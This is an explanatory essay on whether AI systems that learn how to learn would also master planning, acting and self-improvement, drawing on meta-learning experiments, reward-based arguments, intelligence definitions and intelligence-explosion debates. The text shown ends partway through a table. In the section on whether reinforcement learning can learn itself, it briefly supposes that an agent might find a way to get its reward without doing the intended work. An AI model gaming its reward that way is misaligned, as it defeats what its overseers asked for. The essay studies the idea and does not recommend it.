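# Whether AI systems that learn how to learn would also master planning, acting on their environment and improving their own learning

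## What learning to learn is, and what the question asks

Learning to learn, or meta-learning, means training an AI system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster or from less experience. Researchers have worked on this since the 1980s, first in small experimental programs and later in neural networks that classify images, navigate mazes and control robots. A long-standing hope is that a machine good enough at learning could learn to plan, to operate software or a robot arm, and perhaps to improve the way it learns, so people might not have to build these abilities one at a time.

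The question is whether an AI system that learned how to learn would also master planning, acting on its environment and improving its own learning. These abilities may follow from learning how to learn, or each may need something more, such as different training, a body or a reliable way to tell whether a change was an improvement. The answer depends on what "learning", "planning" and "master" mean, so this section defines them first.

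### The basic terms

A program learns when experience makes it better at some task. For example, a spam filter has learned if it misfiles fewer messages after ten thousand labeled examples than after a hundred. In reinforcement learning, the system isn't given the right answers. It acts and receives a number, the reward, which shows how well things went but not what it should have done instead. It must use these rewards to build a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones. Unlike the spam filter, the system must try actions to find out how much reward they bring, and each try uses a turn it could have spent on the best action it has found so far.

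Acting on the environment means choosing actions that bring about an intended state in software or the physical world, such as a file in the right folder or a cup on the shelf. Planning is narrower, because it means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where the sequence leads. This requires a world model, an internal model that predicts what the environment will do after an action. A system can act well without planning if it has stored which action worked best in each situation, but it then has trouble in new situations.

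### The inner and the outer loop

An agent that trains in a single maze learns the way through that maze. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts it with an agent that trains in many mazes from a broad class and learns a general strategy for exploring new ones. This second agent learns in two loops. In the inner loop, it finds out where the walls are in one maze. The outer loop is slower, runs across all the mazes, and changes how the inner loop learns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for a system that learns from examples, where the inner loop runs over the examples of one task and the outer loop runs over the set of tasks.

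Turing Post, an online publication about AI, breaks the procedure into steps in a guide it updated in August 2026. Slightly simplified, they are these:

1. Draw one task from the family of training tasks.
2. Let the system adapt to it for a limited time. This is the inner loop. Some systems adapt by adjusting their weights (the numbers inside a neural network that fix its behavior), others only by keeping a memory of what has happened.
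3. Score the system after it has adapted. If the task is to tell five kinds of object apart from one photograph of each, the score comes from different photographs, since otherwise memorizing would do as well as learning.
4. Adjust whatever the tasks share, such as the starting weights or the way the memory works, so that adapting would have gone better. This is the outer loop. Go back to the first step.

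After many rounds the researchers give the system a task it has never met and measure how fast it improves.

Beck and colleagues formalize this by treating a learning algorithm as a function f that turns D, everything that has happened to the system on one task, into a policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people design f. In meta-reinforcement learning, f has adjustable settings θ, and the outer loop looks for the θ that gives the highest average reward over tasks from the family. People also choose whether the early attempts on a new task count toward that reward, which matters in practice. A robot that isn't penalized for breaking a few plates while it finds its way around will learn to explore more boldly than one penalized for every plate.

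They illustrate this with a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and the pots are hidden in a cupboard. Training from scratch in each new home would take too long and would be dangerous at the start, so the makers train the robot in many kitchens, where it learns how to get to know a new one. The robot then needs less training in each home, but the makers need far more training data in total. Its way of learning also fits the kitchens it trained in, so it may work poorly in a very different one.

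The inner loop does not have to change any weights. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network, a kind that carries a memory from one step to the next, and told it at each step what it had just done and what reward that had brought. Then they froze the weights. The network went on improving within each new task, because the learning now took place in its memory. When they withheld the reward information, it did no better than chance. (Language models do something similar with the text in front of them, which researchers call in-context learning.)

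### An example with two-armed slot machines

In one of their experiments, Wang and colleagues used a family of slot machines with two arms each. On every machine, one arm, chosen at random, pays a coin 90% of the time, and the other pays a coin 10% of the time. The first pull therefore pays 0.5 coins on average, whichever arm is pulled.

If a learner pulls the left arm once on 1,000 such machines, left is the good arm on about 500 of them, and 450 of those pay. On the other 500, left is the bad arm, and 50 of those pay. So 450 of the 500 wins come from a good arm, and pulling left again on those 500 machines brings 450 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 410 coins, or 0.82 per pull. Of the 500 losses, 450 come from a bad arm, so switching to the right arm also brings 0.82 per pull. A learner that knows the family therefore stays after a win, switches after a loss, and averages 0.82 coins on its second pull.

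A learner that has drawn no lesson from earlier machines, and so ignores its first result, has an expected payout of 0.5. UCB, a respected general-purpose method, also has an expected payout of 0.5, because it pulls every arm once before comparing them, so its second pull goes to the other arm whatever happened on the first. Thompson sampling, another standard method, makes a random guess at each arm's payout rate in line with the evidence so far and pulls the arm with the higher guess. If it starts out treating every rate as equally likely, it follows the first result two times in three and has an expected payout of about 0.61.

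A programmer could write the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" by hand, and it would earn the same 0.82, so the behavior alone does not show that anything has learned to learn. The evidence is that the network learned the rule from earlier machines and would have learned a different rule from different machines. If the good arm swapped sides after every pull, the same training would teach a network to switch after a win and stay after a loss.

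The network doesn't need to be told the odds either, Ortega and colleagues explain, because the training cases already reflect them. Among first wins, nine come from the good arm for every one from the bad arm. An outer loop that only increases total reward will therefore strengthen the tendency to stay with an arm after it wins, and the trained network acts as if it had worked out the probabilities. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested this on prediction and slot-machine tasks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. Their trained agents behaved like the mathematically optimal ones and had a similar computational structure.

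The learned strategy only suits the family of tasks the network trained on, though. In the 2016 experiments, networks trained on machines with linked arms, where a good left arm means a bad right one, did about as well on such machines as the Gittins index, a classical method that is optimal for independent arms. Networks trained on independent arms did worse on the linked machines because they had never learned that one arm's payouts give information about the other. Training on linked arms also hurt performance on independent ones.

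### When the good arm changes

Suppose the good arm changes sides after the twentieth pull. The best strategy for machines that never change is to keep a running count, with each result shifting it by one toward one arm or the other. After twenty pulls, the count is on average 16 in favor of the arm that used to be good. It then falls by about 0.8 per pull, so the learner needs another twenty pulls or so to get back to even. During that time it keeps pulling an arm that now pays only 10% of the time, so the change costs it about 16 coins.

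A cruder learner that looks only at its last result does much better here. Its expected payoff is 0.18 coins on the first pull after the change and 0.82 on the next, so it loses less than one coin. On machines that don't change, it earns only about 1.3 fewer coins over twenty pulls than the learner that counts. Which habit is better depends on how often machines in the family change.

An outer loop can learn that fact too, if the training includes it. Wang and colleagues trained a network on machines whose good arm changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, without telling it which kind it was in. The network learned to weigh recent results more heavily in the fast episodes, and it lost fewer coins than UCB, Thompson sampling or the best learner that updated at a fixed rate.

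The same problem appears in models that weren't specially trained on slot machines. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model, all old by now, on two slot-machine arms that paid out 75% and 25% of the time. At the least random setting, the models found the better arm and then stuck to it, switching after only 1% to 10% of their losses. This works well as long as the odds don't change. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), the rewarded arm changed at trial 50, and in some runs the model Centaur kept pulling the old arm to the end, even though its training data included a task with such reversals. Stronger models can do better. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a Gemini model and an OpenAI model coped well with a card-sorting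 game whose rule changed without notice.

The most recent results, from November 2026, are for small, fast models that return a single choice and no text. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested several of them, along with some general models of similar size, on a two-armed machine with changing rewards. The best chose the better arm 69% of the time, matching the benchmark's reference score, while others scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing. On the card-sorting game, no open-weight model got more than 32% of its choices right when playing for itself, compared with 25% for guessing.

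### Where the idea comes from

Turing (1950) proposed writing a simple program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing a program to imitate an adult's. Nobody would get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process has an inner loop, in which the program is educated, and an outer loop, in which a human tries new programs by hand. Turing compared the process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster because an experimenter who could trace a weakness to its cause would not have to wait for a chance mutation to fix it. He had built one such child machine, but said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to be called a success.

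Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted the machine to run the outer loop as well. In his 1987 diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, he argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, "solving it, and improving the strategies employed to solve it", and that there was no reason to stop at one level of improvement. He acknowledged that his results included no concrete case of a system working on itself; the computers of the time were far too small.

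Thrun and Pratt (1998) brought research on learning to learn together in the book *Learning to Learn*. Wang and colleagues take their definition from it: a system learns to learn if, on average, it improves faster on each new task than it did on earlier ones. In one chapter, *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, Thrun (1998) compared several such methods on object recognition. With little training data, all of them were more accurate than comparable methods that learned each task separately.

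### Three claims

The question bundles together three claims, and each can be true while the others are false.

The first is that a system has learned how to learn. Thrun and Pratt's definition gives a fair test of this: whether experience with earlier tasks makes the system improve faster with experience on a new one. A high score on the new task is not enough, because the system may already have known the answer. The slot-machine network passes this test for its own family of machines.

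Learning how to learn does not necessarily carry over to planning and acting, as an image classifier shows: it may have learned how to learn a new kind of object from one photograph, but it never acts on anything. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of one branch of reinforcement learning, still gives a reason for optimism: if the environment requires an agent to have some property, training will produce that property without anyone designing it in.

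Wang and colleagues found a small case of this. In their two-step task, each first choice usually leads to a particular one of two places, but a quarter of the time it leads to the other. One of the places is much more rewarding. Suppose the agent lands in the unexpected place and gets a reward there. An agent that merely repeats rewarded choices will make the same choice again, while one that uses a model of how choices lead to places will switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the reward. The trained network switched, although the algorithm that trained it does not look ahead. Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other possible explanations. They had also adapted the task so that looking ahead would bring more reward, so the result leaves open what happens when the training tasks never require planning.

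The remaining claim is that a system that gets better at learning also gets better at improving its own learning. This did not happen in the slot-machine experiments. The network improved at slot machines, but that gave it no way to do the work of the outer loop, which the researchers still did themselves. They chose the training algorithm and the tasks, ran the training with 100 different settings in the first experiment, and reported the average of the best five.

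A system can also improve learning without being able to act in the world. Some researchers train learned optimizers, networks whose only function is to adjust the weights of other networks during training. Turing Post describes one from 2026, µLO, that still works when the networks it trains are wider, deeper or trained for longer than those it learned on. It cannot do tasks such as booking a flight, and it is not designed to improve itself.

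Even a system that could improve itself might not keep doing so for long. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that a machine that can build another as intelligent as itself cannot necessarily improve without limit. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" requires each machine to design a better one. Hall also recalls that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field of AI, listed self-improvement among the topics to study, and that the learning programs of the following decades could learn only within an area their makers had defined in advance. That limit on breadth is a separate matter from whether their learning made them better at learning.

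### What "master" could mean

Mastering planning, for example, could mean being able to do it at all, learning it from as little experience as a human needs, or getting it right nearly every time. These standards differ greatly, and another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows all the differences at once.

Wang and colleagues copied a 1949 study in which the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After a few trials, Harlow replaced them with two new objects. The monkey had to guess on the first trial with each new pair, but after long practice with many pairs, it chose correctly from the second trial on. Wang and colleagues gave networks the same problem, using photographs on a simulated screen. The best networks also chose correctly from the second trial on, with pictures that had never appeared in training.

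So the networks could do the task, and they needed only one example from a new pair, which no human could beat. Whether they learned from as little experience as a human depends on which experience is counted. The networks had first practiced on roughly 100,000 episodes. People also bring a lifetime of practice to a new task, but they practiced on other things, and they can apply what they learned to tasks that look nothing like those. A comparison favors the networks if it counts only the new pair, and favors people if it counts the networks' earlier practice but ignores theirs.

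Reliability was the weak point. Even with the best settings and the better of two network designs, only 43% of training runs ended in near-perfect play. With the simpler design, 26% did. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions. Turing expected something like this from any machine that learns, because learned processes never give completely certain results, and "if they did they could not be unlearnt."

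## The case that a general learner would master the rest

Several prominent researchers think that planning, acting and self-improvement would come with a general enough ability to learn. Some argue from how rewards affect a learner, and others from the history of AI, a definition of intelligence or the example of the human species. Their arguments support different parts of the conclusion.

### Reward as the source of every ability

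*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the boldest version of this case. It proposes that every ability people associate with intelligence serves the single goal of getting as much reward as possible. In the paper's example, a squirrel that wants to be less hungry must recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. The squirrel needs no separate reward for planning, because planning badly would leave it hungry.

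The claim would be trivial if designers had to pick a special reward for each ability, but Silver and colleagues think almost any reward will work if the world is complicated enough. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. It could start by learning to tell pebbles apart and pick them up. To collect many more, it would have to understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company.

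The argument assumes that the environment repeatedly puts the agent in situations where it can't get much reward without a certain ability, and that the agent can keep adjusting its behavior to get more reward. If both assumptions hold, the agent must eventually acquire the ability.

Silver and colleagues explain learning to learn in the same way. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, get injured or live through a drought, so fixed habits won't keep it fed. Meta-learning researchers usually provide this variety through a set of separate tasks, but one long life in a complicated world could provide it too. Some knowledge can't be learned this way because an animal needs it before it has had any chance to learn, as when a newborn gazelle has to run from a lion.

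The main evidence offered for this view is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned them all together, and its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The same algorithm also learned chess. But this is weak evidence about planning, because AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game and a procedure for searching through future moves. It learned only which moves were worth examining and how good a position was.

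The second premise is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. Suppose the pebble collector picks up 100 pebbles a day by hand, and that a machine would take 30 days to build and then collect 1,000 a day. Over a year, the machine would bring in 335,000 pebbles and collecting by hand 36,500, so building it earns far more reward. But an agent that tries building for one day learns only that it collected 100 fewer pebbles. Unless it can predict what a finished machine would do, it has to build one by luck before it can learn that doing so increases its reward. So it may need some ability to plan before it can learn from reward to plan better.

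Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will learn successfully in practice. Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), complains that they mostly repeat the thesis and point out that known solutions are consistent with it, which makes it "so vague as to be almost meaningless." His complaint is unfair to the Go example, which is specific, but reasonable for the squirrel and the pebbles, which illustrate what an agent would need without showing that any agent has learned it. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) rejects a different assumption, that a single number is an adequate reward for a general intelligence.

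### Learning from experience

Two of the four, Silver and Sutton, returned to the subject with a more practical proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Language models learn mainly from what people have written. Silver and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out, and that a system that imitates people can't discover what no person knows. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions gets better data as it improves. Their example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

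They want agents to learn through one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations, and to act through computers and instruments as well as chat. They also want rewards to come from the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, whereas an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess. For a user who wants to get fitter, the agent's reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's satisfaction would change how much each measure counts over time.

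In this proposal, Silver and Sutton suggest building a world model and a planning method rather than relying on planning to appear by itself. They expect experience to make the model accurate. A health assistant, for example, could use a world model to predict how a user's heart rate and sleep would change if it recommended a gym, compare that with the predicted effect of recommending a podcast, and correct the model when the predictions turned out wrong. The proposal is easier to believe than the 2021 hypothesis, but it gives less support to the idea that planning follows from learning alone.

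Sutton has also proposed a design called OaK, which would learn more of the components it uses for planning. The notes titled *The Era of Experience* (2025) describe an OaK agent that would find its own subgoals, learn a skill for reaching each one, and learn a model of where each skill leads. It could then plan with steps like "drive to the airport" instead of "move one foot forward by a centimeter". This kind of planning might help the pebble collector by letting it treat building a machine as a single step.

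Silver and Sutton are more cautious about acting in the real world. They write that reinforcement learning agents mastered board games and video games but did not move from simulators with exact rewards to open-ended problems with unclear ones. They think agents that can use computers the way people do, together with newer learning methods, will make this possible. They also expect the physical world to slow self-improvement, since even an AI-designed drug needs long trials.

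### Algorithms that produce AI

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, is less confident in any single learner. Clune observes that most AI researchers work on one part of an AI system at a time and assume that somebody will later combine the parts. Clune lists dozens of them, including world models, planning algorithms and ways to learn new things without forgetting old ones. Combining them could take a project on the scale of the Apollo program. The alternative is an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, which would learn the parts and how they fit together.

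One premise comes from the history of computer vision. Researchers first tried to program it by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors by hand and let the machine learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the machine learn everything, which worked better and carried over to more tasks. Clune expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself. The other premise is that such an algorithm has already succeeded once, because evolution by natural selection, which is simple and unintelligent, produced the human mind.

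Clune says an AI-GA would rest on three pillars. The first is an outer loop that searches for better architectures, or ways of wiring up a neural network. By 2019 such searches had found designs that beat human ones on standard image tests. The second is an outer loop that learns the learning algorithm, as in the slot-machine experiments. Clune cites the same 2016 work as a tentative sign that a trained network can learn to plan. The third is an algorithm that creates the environments in which agents learn, including the rewards, and puts those environments in a useful order. Clune considered this pillar the hardest and the least studied.

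The third pillar matters most here because Clune introduces it to overcome a limit on what agents can learn. Agents that play virtual soccer against each other will not learn to drive, write poetry or do science, however long they play, because the game doesn't require these skills. On this view, even a superb learner would not master the other abilities in a fixed, narrow environment, because it needs a continuing supply of new problems. Clune describes an early experiment in which Brant and Stanley used a program to generate a growing collection of mazes, each solvable by at least one agent.

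Clune's position also conflicts with the later view that nearly any reward will do. For a very ambitious goal, measuring progress can be useless or misleading. An experimenter who tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests could not tell which ones to breed, since they would all score zero. Rewarding engineers for heating food faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came from work on radar. The pebble machine has the same problem on a small scale. *Reward is enough* therefore needs a world where many intermediate steps each bring some reward, and Clune's third pillar is a proposal for making such a world.

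The argument from evolution shows that the approach can work, but leaves open whether researchers could get enough computation for it. Clune grants that evolution used an unfathomable amount and that researchers would need a version that uses far less. Clune thought this approach was more likely than not to produce general AI before the part-by-part approach did, but was very unsure.

### A definition that already includes acting well

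Legg and Hutter took a different approach and asked what it would mean for any machine to be intelligent. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of these expected rewards across environments. The weights depend on K(μ), the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of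 about one in a million.

Some environments must be given more weight than others, because there are infinitely many of them, and according to the no-free-lunch theorems no learner would beat any other if every possible task counted equally. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* rejects that justification but supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments.

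An agent can't get a high score by being good at only one thing. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a V close to 1 for chess. But chess takes many bits to describe, so it adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue fails at nearly everything else. Legg and Hutter place it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. To come near the maximum, an agent must do well in nearly all the simple environments and in many of the more complex ones. It isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to learn from experience.

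A high score requires planning too, as Legg and Hutter show with a playground slide. The agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down on the next turn for a larger one. All rewards halve with each turn. If resting now is worth 1 point, resting for two turns brings 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 points, while climbing and then sliding brings 0 + 8 = 8. An agent that considers only the next reward never climbs, so it scores lower than one that looks two turns ahead.

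A system with a high Υ plans and acts well by definition, but the formula doesn't show whether training on many tasks would produce such a system. The slot-machine network learned to learn, though its Υ would be tiny. Υ also gives little weight to practical settings. A full description of a particular kitchen would surely take thousands of bits, which would give that kitchen a weight below 2^−1000, so an agent could fail in every kitchen on Earth and lose almost nothing from its score. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that humans, whose brains suit human senses and surroundings, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

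The definition doesn't include self-improvement. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every environment consistent with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI follows one fixed rule and never improves it. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K in every case. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore presents a version that a computer can estimate.

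### The example of humans

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses humans as evidence that a general learner is possible. Natural selection shaped the human brain for a fairly narrow life of finding food, making simple tools and getting along with a small group. None of our ancestors survived because they were good at orbital mechanics, yet people with essentially the same brain worked it out and landed on the moon. This would be very surprising if the abilities that helped on the savanna were a collection of separate tricks. It makes more sense if selection for solving many everyday problems produced an ability that also works on problems nobody had faced before.

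The same reasoning applied to AI gives some hope that what a system learns from a limited range of training tasks will transfer to very different ones. Yudkowsky is cautious about related evidence from the growth of our ancestors' brains. A bigger brain uses more energy, so it spreads only if its benefits outweigh that extra energy use. Yudkowsky therefore reads the growth as a sign that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the wiring was improving. The growth doesn't directly show how much intelligence a given increase in size adds, so it would be a mistake to infer from it what a larger neural network can do.

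The main reply is that much of human success came from culture. Our species is around 300,000 years old and spent nearly all of that time without writing or rockets. The brain changed little over the last few thousand years, while the knowledge each generation inherited grew enormously. About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo program, using mathematics and metalworking developed over centuries. A human who grew up alone would not have reached the moon in any number of lifetimes. When Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated in late 2008 how quickly an AI could improve itself, Hanson gave culture much more of the credit for human success than Yudkowsky did.

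Culture can't be the whole explanation, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn engineering. Something about the human brain lets people take in what others know and add to it. But if culture is part of the explanation, the human example shows that many capable learners who share their results over a long time can master fields far from the ones they evolved for. It is much weaker evidence about what one learner could do alone. A language model, though, starts with a large part of the written knowledge that people took thousands of years to build up, so it may not need to repeat that process. It then matters whether the model can add to that knowledge.

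### A machine that designs machines

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known argument for self-improvement. Good imagines a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good concludes that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

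The first step in Good's argument is sound, because a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. But it doesn't apply to a system whose only strength is learning. Good assumes that the machine can already do everything, including design machines, which a learner would still have to learn. To apply his argument here, one must also assume that a good enough learner would learn machine design as it learns other subjects.

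People build AI in teams of hundreds or thousands and draw on each other's results, so a machine slightly better than the best engineer might still do worse than a whole laboratory, although its owners could run many copies. An intelligence explosion also requires that each improvement make the next one easier to find, or at least not much harder. Researchers use growth models of self-improvement to examine this assumption.

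### Can reinforcement learning learn itself?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that reward is enough to produce each of a list of abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence. Samuel Allen Alexander, a researcher at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, points out in a 2021 reply, *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, that the list leaves out the ability to design reinforcement learning agents. Researchers at DeepMind have this ability, so an AI with all human abilities must have it too. If reward is enough for every ability, an agent should be able to learn this one from reward in some environment.

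Alexander uses "design" to mean writing the code of a new agent. Ordinary learning in the inner loop, where an agent updates its own weights, doesn't count, just as a person who reads a book has not designed a human being. This definition also means that no one could ever finish showing these abilities one at a time. Once someone shows that an agent can learn chess, they would have to show that an agent can design an agent that learns chess, then that an agent can design such designers, and so on.

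Alexander suggests an environment that might cut this short:

1. The environment picks a number at random and asks the agent to write a "child" agent in that many keystrokes, along with a proof that the child really is an agent and won't get stuck in an endless computation.
2. It measures how good the child is.
3. It gives the measurement to the parent as a reward and starts again.

Fixing the number of keystrokes per child stops a parent from scoring higher by writing many trivial children. If a trivial child worth 1 point took 10 keystrokes and a better one worth 2 points took 100, a parent could write ten trivial children and collect 10 points in the time it takes to earn 2. The second step is unsolved because there is no agreed measure of how good an agent is. Alexander considers Legg and Hutter's Υ, which no computer can calculate, and the approximation by Legg and Veness. Running good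 existing agents in this environment would test the hypothesis, though Alexander doubts that they would succeed dramatically.

A defender could say that the pebble collector would learn to design agents anyway, because more agents collect more pebbles. Alexander answers that nobody could be sure of this, since a clever agent may find a way to get the reward without designing other agents. A defender could also say that evolution already produced intelligence by rewarding organisms, and Silver and colleagues do treat reproductive success as one kind of reward. Alexander replies that no one can say what the reward would be. A mutation that brings more children but makes them sensitive to heat looks like a success for many generations, until a heat wave kills all the descendants. This reply is weaker against Clune, who uses evolution as an example of an outer loop and doesn't need organisms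 to receive rewards.

The defenders' best answer is experimental, and some of the evidence is older than the objection. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues, including Silver and Singh, tried to let a machine discover the rule by which an agent learns from reward. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025). A population of agents learned in many complex environments while an outer loop adjusted the learning rule to improve their performance. The resulting rule, Disco57, beat every existing hand-designed rule on the standard set of Atari games. The outer loop had used those same games, so results elsewhere matter more. Oh and colleagues found that the rule also worked in unfamiliar environments, including the dungeon game NetHack, and that a second rule,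 discovered with a more varied set of environments, was stronger still.

This answers part of the objection. A machine found a learning rule better than the ones experts had written, and the researchers, who had no direct measure of how good a rule was, used the agents' results in a large collection of games instead. But an outer loop that people had built searched for the rule, while the agents only played the games.

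*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* comes closer to what Alexander asked for, because the result is code. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an evolutionary search keeps the good ones, to write new learning algorithms for games with hidden information. Some of these algorithms outperformed the best existing methods. But AlphaEvolve's language models could already program, largely because they had learned from so much human-written code, so the system is not a reinforcement learner that discovered algorithm design by pursuing reward. Both projects also go no further than the first of Alexander's demands. They produced better ways to learn games, but the agents that use them are not built to design the next learning algorithm.

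## The case that learning ability does not carry over by itself

Critics have several unrelated reasons to doubt that a good learner would master everything else, so answering one may not answer the others. Some deny that learning is a single ability that can be improved. Others accept that it is, but think a learner would be limited by mathematics, its surroundings, missing feedback or a shortage of further improvements.

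### Whether there is one ability to improve

Robin Hanson's "The Betterness Explosion" (2011) parodies the intelligence explosion. It imagines someone who discovers a general theory of "betterness" and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organized. The theory also makes this person better at betterness theory, and after a few rounds of improvement the person rules the world. The story sounds silly because nobody expects such a theory to exist. Hanson thinks that people who predict an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. An intelligent person, firm or machine has many useful abilities, and most ideas for improving one ability do little for the others.

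Hanson allows one exception, which is that removing a handicap can improve many abilities at once. For example, a person on a drug so strong that they can hardly think will get better at nearly everything when it wears off. The exception may matter for AI because a model that forgets yesterday's work has such a handicap, and fixing it might help with almost any long task.

In a 2010 essay in the same collection, Hanson compares minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city, yet nobody understands in depth why it works so well. Hanson doubts that a brilliant theory of cities would let anyone design a vastly better one from scratch, because a city works by getting many interdependent details right. He expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason. He was still skeptical in *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*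 (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), where he pointed out that firms are already superintelligences of a sort and improve only slowly.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, divides intelligence differently, into learning and competence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2018) explains that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. Drexler's 2019 report of the same name for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, adds that an expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still solve them. Learning and competence usually go together in people, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing it. The released version can work for years without learning anything. Developers can also transfer a skill by copying a file.

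A system might therefore be superb at learning without yet being good at anything else. This is true, but it only slightly weakens the opposing view, whose defenders claim only that such a system would acquire the other abilities in time. Drexler even considers general learning algorithms very plausible. The distinction between learning and using a skill is also less clear in systems that have learned to learn. The slot-machine network kept learning while its weights were frozen, so using its skill and learning were the same activity.

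Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute also argues that AI could help to improve AI faster and faster without any system rewriting itself. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for network architectures, and none of them requires a system that is good at everything. Specialized systems could take over one task after another. Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Someone can therefore accept Good's conclusion and still doubt that a single master learner would cause the explosion.

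Language models have since weakened part of the argument. Reviewing the report four years later in *reframing superintelligence llms 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services. Instead, a single general technology translates, summarizes, converses and writes code. He concedes that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercuts his claim that a strongly general agent would be too complex to build easily. Language models also count against Hanson's view, because learning to predict text improved a wide range of abilities together. But Drexler notes that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs with further training and prompts. He also thinks the models confirm that learning can be separated from acting, since they learned a great deal about the world without doing anything in it.

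### No learner is best at everything

A mathematical result sets a limit on any general method. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. A problem, f, assigns a value to each of a finite number of options. A search method, a, chooses which option to look at next, given the values it has found so far. If d is the list of values it finds after looking at m different options, then for any two methods a₁ and a₂:

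Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂), summed over all problems f

Any score that depends only on the list d therefore has the same average for both methods. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the others.

Three boxes are enough to show this. Boxes A, B and C stand in a row, and each may hold a coin or be empty, so there are 2³ = 8 possible arrangements. A searcher may open two boxes and always starts with A. The "neighbor rule" assumes that adjacent boxes tend to be alike, so the searcher opens B next if A holds a coin and C if A is empty. The "opposite rule" reverses both choices.

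| A, B, C | Coins found with the neighbor rule | Coins found with the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, coin | 1 | 0 |
| empty, coin, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, coin, coin | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, coin | 1 | 2 |
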